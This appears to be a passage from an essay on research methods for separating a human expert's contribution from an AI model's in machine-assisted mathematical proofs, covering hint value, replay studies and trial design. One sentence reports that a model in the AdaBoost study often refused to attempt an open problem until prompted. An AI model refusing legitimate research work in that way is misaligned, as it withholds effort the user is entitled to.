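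On tests without a proof checker, it is harder to tell whether a person and a model reasoned together or the person just picked the better answer. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, the people got 55.5% right and the language model GPT-4o got 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 points, to about 80%. But if the two made their mistakes independently, at least one would be right 87% of the time, so a person who always knew whose answer to trust could have beaten the actual pairs without any joint reasoning.

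Riedl and Weidmann count choosing well between answers as synergy. They also found gains on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so choosing between answers doesn't explain all of the gains. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a theorem that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining human and machine uses only their overall accuracy. A proof checker avoids this problem because it examines each proof, whoever wrote it.

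### The price of a hint

One way to price an expert's hint is to count the runs it replaces. Suppose a run succeeds with probability *p* without the hint and *q* with it. The chance that *n* independent unhinted runs all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so they match one hinted run when 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = *q*. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.2% and *q* = 20%, a single run with the hint has the same chance of success as about 111 runs without it. If *p* is 10% and *q* is still 20%, it has the same chance as only about two.

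At $12 each, roughly what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost per problem in the second round of First Proof, the 110 extra runs would cost about $1,300. At the $300 limit that Adamczewski and Bloom set for each hard Erdős conjecture, they could cost $33,000. Whether the model "needed" the expert therefore depends partly on how many runs someone can afford. A subscriber who can afford one unhinted run has a 0.2% chance of success, while a company that can afford a thousand has an 86% chance of at least one success.

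Gowers sketches a related measure in his part of Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. He defines *k* as the length in bits of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. Without the hints, an expert could try all 2^*k* possible lists, so he suggests measuring the proof's difficulty by something like 2^*k* + *t*, where *t* is the time the reconstruction takes. A hint that picks out one of 111 equally likely routes carries just under seven bits.

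Gowers tries the idea on the unit distance conjecture. His first hint is to look for a counterexample, which would take only one bit to specify in a book of standard hints. He thinks the hint is worth more than that, because most experts believed the conjecture and he had never thought of trying to disprove it. For a model, the hint's value likewise depends on how often the model would attempt a disproof without it. If it would do so in half of its runs, the hint only doubles its chances, but if it would do so in one run out of fifty, the hint is worth about fifty runs.

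The next hint leads the expert to generalise Erdős's square grid by treating its points as numbers in an algebraic system. Will Sawin, another of the paper's authors, gave a third hint, to use a sequence of ever larger number systems while keeping the relevant primes small. He thought an expert would probably still need more help.

OpenAI's model seems to have needed none of these hints. Alon and colleagues write that it generated the proof "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex. Gowers likewise writes that the model solved the problem with no human intervention after receiving it. This is good evidence of an unaided run, although the nine mathematicians joined only after the model had finished. They don't report how many other attempts failed, so we can't calculate *p* or say what Gowers's hints would have saved.

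### When more runs don't help

The formula holds only if the runs are independent. If the model takes the same wrong route every time, more runs add almost nothing, and a hint that changes the route is worth more than the formula implies. If *p* is zero, ln(1 − *p*) is also zero, and no number of runs can replace the hint.

But it is hard to show that *p* is zero, because a model with a 2.3% chance of success per run will still fail 128 times in a row about one time in twenty. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 hard maths problems on which Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, had failed all 128 attempts. When they gave it 128 fresh attempts at each problem, without help, it solved 19% of the problems.

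Before-and-after comparisons can overstate what experts contribute. If researchers collect problems that a model has failed on and then add an expert, some of the later successes would have come on a second try without her. The AIM system failed to solve the composite-materials problem alone and succeeded after experts joined in, but for this reason its success is weaker evidence for the experts' contribution than it appears.

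Labiad and colleagues then tested hints, in the published experiment that comes closest to comparing expert direction with encouragement. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters wrote up to ten hints for each problem, and the researchers split the 128 attempts among them. Writing the hints took less than 0.3% of the computing power used for the attempts, so the conditions being compared used almost the same amount.

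| Hints given to Qwen2.5-32B | Problems solved within 128 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| Generic advice, such as breaking the problem into parts | 22.6% |
| Trained model's hints for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Untrained small model's hints for this problem | 28.9% |
| Trained small model's hints for this problem | 39.2% |

The training rewarded the small model when its hints led the larger one to correct answers. About 15 points of the 20-point gain depended on the hints matching the problem. On a second set of problems, generic advice didn't help, but the trained model's hints raised the rate from 11.3% to 18.6%. Almost none of the hints gave away the answer.

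A mathematician's hints might do better or worse than these. The problems had known answers, and Qwen2.5-32B is far weaker than the models that now prove research theorems. But the rows of the table are a good template. An expert's messages should have to beat both generic advice and messages about the wrong problem, since almost any change to a prompt can make a model abandon an approach that isn't working.

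How many unhinted attempts a hint is worth has to be worked out separately for each problem, because averages can mislead. In the same data, the trained hints raised the average success rate of a single attempt from 0.23% to 2.18%, so by the formula one hinted attempt is worth nearly ten unhinted ones. If every problem had a 2.18% success rate, 128 attempts would solve 94% of the problems, but they solved only 39%. The hints must have made some problems much easier and left many others nearly as hard as before.

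The comparison could also overstate the expert's contribution if the model working alone is set up badly. Labiad and colleagues found a similar problem with an earlier method of giving models hints. Most of the method's apparent advantage disappeared once they let the unhinted model produce more varied answers.

### Replaying a project without its expert

If the messages from a successful collaboration survive, researchers can repeat the project with each mathematical message replaced by "keep going", allow the same number of tokens, and see how often the model still finds a proof. Salim printed his chat with GPT-5 Pro in an appendix, and Anthropic has published detailed transcripts from its zeta project, so some of the necessary records exist.

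Researchers could copy the conversation up to the moment when Salim suggests looking for a straight line below the graph, continue 50 copies with his message and 50 with "keep going", and count the proofs in each group. The difference would measure the effect of that message, given everything he had already typed. The number of copies that failed even with his message would show how lucky the original success was. Replaying all his messages from the start would work less well, because the model's answers would change and his later messages might not fit them. His objection to an estimate, for example, makes no sense if the model never writes that estimate.

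For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement Mowshowitz quotes shows what to withhold from the model, namely Alpöge's two ideas and the setting in which to combine them. One group of runs could get neither, another only the ideas, and a third both. This might be the most informative experiment possible on the steering argument, but Anthropic would have to pay for it and hasn't disclosed what one such run costs.

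#### Restoring the hints one at a time

Most projects involve too many messages to test each one separately. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) settled an open question about AdaBoost, a standard machine-learning method, after roughly two weeks and more than 100 prompts to GPT-5.4 Pro. After the model had repeatedly failed to find a proof, one prompt directed it to look for a disproof. The model also recognised that the problem was open and often refused to try it, so some prompts may have helped only by getting it to make an attempt.

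Researchers could give the model encouragement alone, then add the instruction to look for a disproof, then add progressively more specific hints, and measure the success rate at each step. If the rate rises sharply after the disproof instruction and changes little after that, most of the benefit of the expert's guidance came from that one instruction. The AdaBoost paper reports no such test and states that its observations "do not establish a comparison between model and human research capabilities".

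The order in which hints are restored can matter, because two hints may work only in combination. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition-level problem where a strategy from a human solution and a strategy from a model's solution each failed as guidance, but a selective combination of the two worked. Researchers who restored only the human strategy would wrongly conclude that it was worthless. It is safer to try several orders, and also to remove each hint in turn from the full set.

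Liang and colleagues point out that even correct and relevant guidance can lower a model's success rate. They define the value of a strategy as the probability that a particular model solves a particular problem with that strategy, under a fixed prompting setup. A hint's value therefore depends on the model that receives it. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests agents that run scientific experiments, found that one hint raised a score called coverage by 5 points for Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% interval from 1 to 8. The same hint had no detectable effect for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5.

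The researchers wrote one of the hints in *SciResearch-Eval* after reading records of the test runs, so they retested it on fresh tasks. An expert who restores hints after a theorem is proved has the same advantage of hindsight, because she knows which remarks turned out to matter and may unconsciously sharpen them.

#### Leaks from the published proof

Most replays are uninformative once the proof has been published. A newer model may have been trained on the proof, and any model with web search can look it up. Its success would then show that it can find or remember a proof, which is much less interesting than devising one.

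Using an old model without internet access solves only part of the problem, since the person writing the prompt knows the outcome. Anyone who now asks an old model for a *counterexample* to the Jacobian conjecture is telling it that the conjecture is false, which is the most useful hint available. The replay should use the original wording and a model whose training ended before the announcement, so companies would have to keep their old models. Experts can also leak the answer, because a number theorist who has studied the published proof can't direct the model as if they hadn't seen it.

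### Exchanging the expert for someone else

Another design replaces the expert with a non-expert, who works on the same problems with the same model, hours and message limit. If the non-expert does as well, mathematical training wasn't what mattered. Sumner and Padhi obtained new results from Claude without such training, but no mathematician tried their problems under the same conditions.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Tao, Gómez-Serrano and their colleagues, reports an informal version of this exchange. According to the paper, AlphaEvolve "has always performed much better" when the user was an expert in the problem, and insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved the result significantly. This is a stronger claim than the summary by Balko and colleagues, in which hints mainly saved computing time.

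The paper's claim deserves weight because its authors had a lot of experience with the system. But its conclusions give no rates, and nobody seems to have assigned users to problems at random. The authors found that they got better at prompting with practice. If the experts in a field were also the more practised users, or returned to their favourite problems more often, that would explain some of their advantage.

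An exchange needs several experts, because being good at mathematics isn't the same as being good at directing a model. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with an AI, and the two abilities had a correlation of only 0.64 in the group they could measure best. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew did better with it, but not alone. If this holds for research, a famous mathematician could be a mediocre director, and a trial that tested only Alpöge wouldn't show how much experts add in general.

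The way people and models communicate also has to stay the same. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed a study in which people received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people without the advice. That wasn't true of people who could hold a conversation with the AI.

A document could also substitute for the live expert. *AutoSpec* (2026), a paper on proving that software is correct, gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a guidance file with useful lemmas and templates for common proofs but no solutions. The number of verified proofs rose from 17 to 51. If a file like that did as well as a live expert, her choices during the run would add nothing beyond what her knowledge contributes.

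*AutoformBench* (2026) tested whether models were better at writing advanced mathematics in Lean when they had the human textbook it came from. Claude Opus completed 204 tasks with the book and 200 without it, while Gemini completed 136 and 133. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some runs benefited from the way the book divided up a proof, while some runs without the book found shorter arguments that suited Lean better. A hint can therefore help on some problems and hurt on others even when its average effect is close to zero.

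Finally, another model could take the expert's place, as the small model did for Qwen2.5-32B. This would test the steering argument's third premise, that the model would not have made equally good choices by itself. If a second copy of the same model chose routes as well as the mathematician did, within the same total budget, that premise would be false.

### A randomised trial

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises how Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. This comparison wasn't an experiment, and the two projects differed in their problems, models and budgets as well as in the amount of direction. Random assignment is the standard way to keep such differences from all favouring one side.

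An experiment could use unpublished problems, as First Proof did, with the same model and scaffold throughout. The organisers would randomly assign each problem to expert guidance, encouragement alone or no help. Referees would judge the proofs without knowing the condition. All runs would have the same token limit, including tokens spent on routes the expert later dropped.

Two attempts that use the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time, because the model uses no tokens while it waits for an expert's reply. The organisers should therefore report success rates both for a fixed number of tokens and for a fixed number of days. An expert's direction might raise the success rate for a fixed number of tokens but lower it for a fixed number of days.

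Most of what a small experiment would need already exists. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source scaffold with an option that lets a person steer it. The paper tested the system without steering on open questions that experts had recently posed, and for comparison gave each problem to GPT-5.5 Pro in five independent attempts. Repeating the QED runs with the option switched on could measure the effect of steering.

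#### How many problems it would take

Suppose the true rates are 20% for the model alone and 40% with an expert, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number of problems per group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / 0.2² ≈ 82.

The 0.3 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. The trial needs 164 problems across its two groups. In the invented example at the start of this section, distinguishing the 40% rate with an expert from the 15% rate with encouragement would take about 49 problems per group, but distinguishing that 15% from the unaided 10% would take nearly 700 per group. A trial of realistic size could therefore detect a strong effect of expert direction but leave the effect of encouragement largely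 unknown.

The experiment makes much better use of the problems if the model tries each one twice, once alone and once with an expert. Each attempt can use a fresh copy of the model, which has no memory of the other attempt. Only problems on which the two outcomes differ count as evidence, so the number of problems needed depends on how much the set solved alone overlaps with the set solved with an expert.

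| Solved only alone | Solved only with the expert | Solved both ways | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 32% | 8% | 84 |
| 4% | 24% | 16% | 53 |
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 37 |

In every row the success rates are still 20% and 40%. The first row assumes that success in one condition is independent of success in the other, and even then pairing roughly halves the number of problems needed. In the last row the expert never spoils a problem the model could solve alone, and 37 problems are enough. An expert who has directed the model on a problem will remember it, so different people have to work on that problem without the model.

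A First Proof round has ten problems, which is too few to detect any but very large effects. Suppose the model solved four problems with an expert's help that it failed alone, and failed none with her help that it solved alone. Even if the expert made no difference, there would be a one in eight chance that four such differences all went in the same direction.

Repeated runs reduce a different source of error, the variation between runs on the same problem. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, reports that each model's performance varied greatly between runs. Several runs per problem would give a better estimate for that problem, but no number of runs on a small set of problems would show how the model performs on others.

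Most of the money would go on paying people. If an expert spends two days on each problem, 82 directed runs take 164 working days, and the organisers also have to find the problems and pay the referees. That is a lot of money for a university department but very little for a company that spends $220,000 on attempts at Erdős problems.

### What each explanation predicts

Expert steering may explain why the model found the proof, but there are two simpler explanations. The model may mainly have needed someone to keep it working, or perhaps it would have found the proof anyway with the same compute budget.

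| Design | The expert's choices matter | Persistence matters | The model would succeed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with "keep going" in place of the mathematics | Success rate falls sharply | Little change, but a fall if the encouragement goes too | Little change, with or without encouragement |
| Hints restored one at a time | Rate jumps at particular hints | Messages about another problem help just as much | Rate is high from the start |
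| Non-expert in place of the expert | Non-expert does much worse | Non-expert does as well, and both beat the model alone | Both do about as well as the model alone |
| Randomised trial with matched compute | Expert beats encouragement | Expert and encouragement tie, and both beat the model alone | All three tie |

A real trial would probably show a mixture of the patterns in the table. Labiad's experiment, which used a small model in place of the expert, mostly matched the second column, but generic advice and irrelevant hints also accounted for a few points. The result could also depend on how hard the problems are. An expert may make no difference on problems the model nearly always solves or on problems too hard for both of them, so all of her effect would come from the problems in between.

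None of these designs measures skill at choosing problems, because the organisers choose them for everyone. A separate experiment could have experts and non-experts each pick twenty problems from the same long list, then have the model try all of them unaided. If the model solved more of the experts' picks, and those were as interesting as the non-experts' picks, then the experts would have contributed through their choice of problems.

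### Correct proofs and missing authors

Checking the finished proof can't replace any of these experiments. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof, listed the axioms it depends on and replayed every file through Lean's kernel. A second, independently written kernel then checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind the main theorems. These checks would have given the same results if Alpöge had typed every line himself or if Claude had worked from a single prompt, because they cover only the proof and not the conversation that led to it.

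Torres notes that the Lean community's checks correspond to four questions that Kevin Buzzard posted eight days before the proof came out. Buzzard asked whether the Lean statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the files compile, whether they prove that statement, and whether the proof depends on a flaw in Lean's kernel. These are the right questions for checking that the proof is correct, but they don't address who had the ideas.

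Jiang and colleagues distinguish between rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it and independently reconstructing the argument. Rubinstein rebuilt a formal proof. Separating the expert's contribution from the model's requires rerunning the process, and for that other people need the prompts, the model version, the settings and the failed branches. Such an experiment can still use Lean to check proofs by the same standard in every condition.

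### Subtracting what AI can reproduce

In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes a way to assess the human part of a paper without running a trial. Guo argues that readers should subtract every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The rest is the human contribution, which might include the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept.

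Guo's proposal compares the finished work with what a model could have done alone, which is the right baseline for the steering argument. It also treats every paper the same way, so nobody has to guess from the prose whether an author secretly used AI. In the invented trial, subtracting what the model could do alone leaves the expert with 30 points, while subtracting what the expert could do alone leaves the model with 35. Guo doesn't need the second subtraction because he wants to judge people's work. His method can identify an indispensable human contribution, but it can't divide the credit for a joint result.

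It is also hard to apply, because someone has to state a lemma before we can test whether a model can reproduce it, and the statement may be the main contribution. Any decent model can prove both of Ruth's lemmas about odd divisors and powers of 2 once it has them. A reader who subtracted the two proofs might conclude that she had done almost nothing, even though the useful step was splitting the problem into those lemmas. Guo would presumably credit her with the split as a decisive reformulation, but only if the tools couldn't have found it from the original question, which we can only find out by running them on that question unaided.

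"Can reproduce" also needs a specified budget and date. If a hint would take 111 runs to match, a company could reproduce it, but a student perhaps could not. The date matters because a step that no tool could manage in January may be routine by December, and the author's contribution would then shrink although her paper hadn't changed. If the test takes place after publication, the tool may have had access to the paper.

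A workable version of Guo's test would give the original question and a stated budget to the best model available when the author finished the work, without internet access. Guo prefers that public disclosures describe what the tools did without advertising a particular product, and he would keep exact system details in a separate record when they are technically necessary. They are nearly always necessary for his own test, because nobody can rerun the baseline without knowing which model was used.
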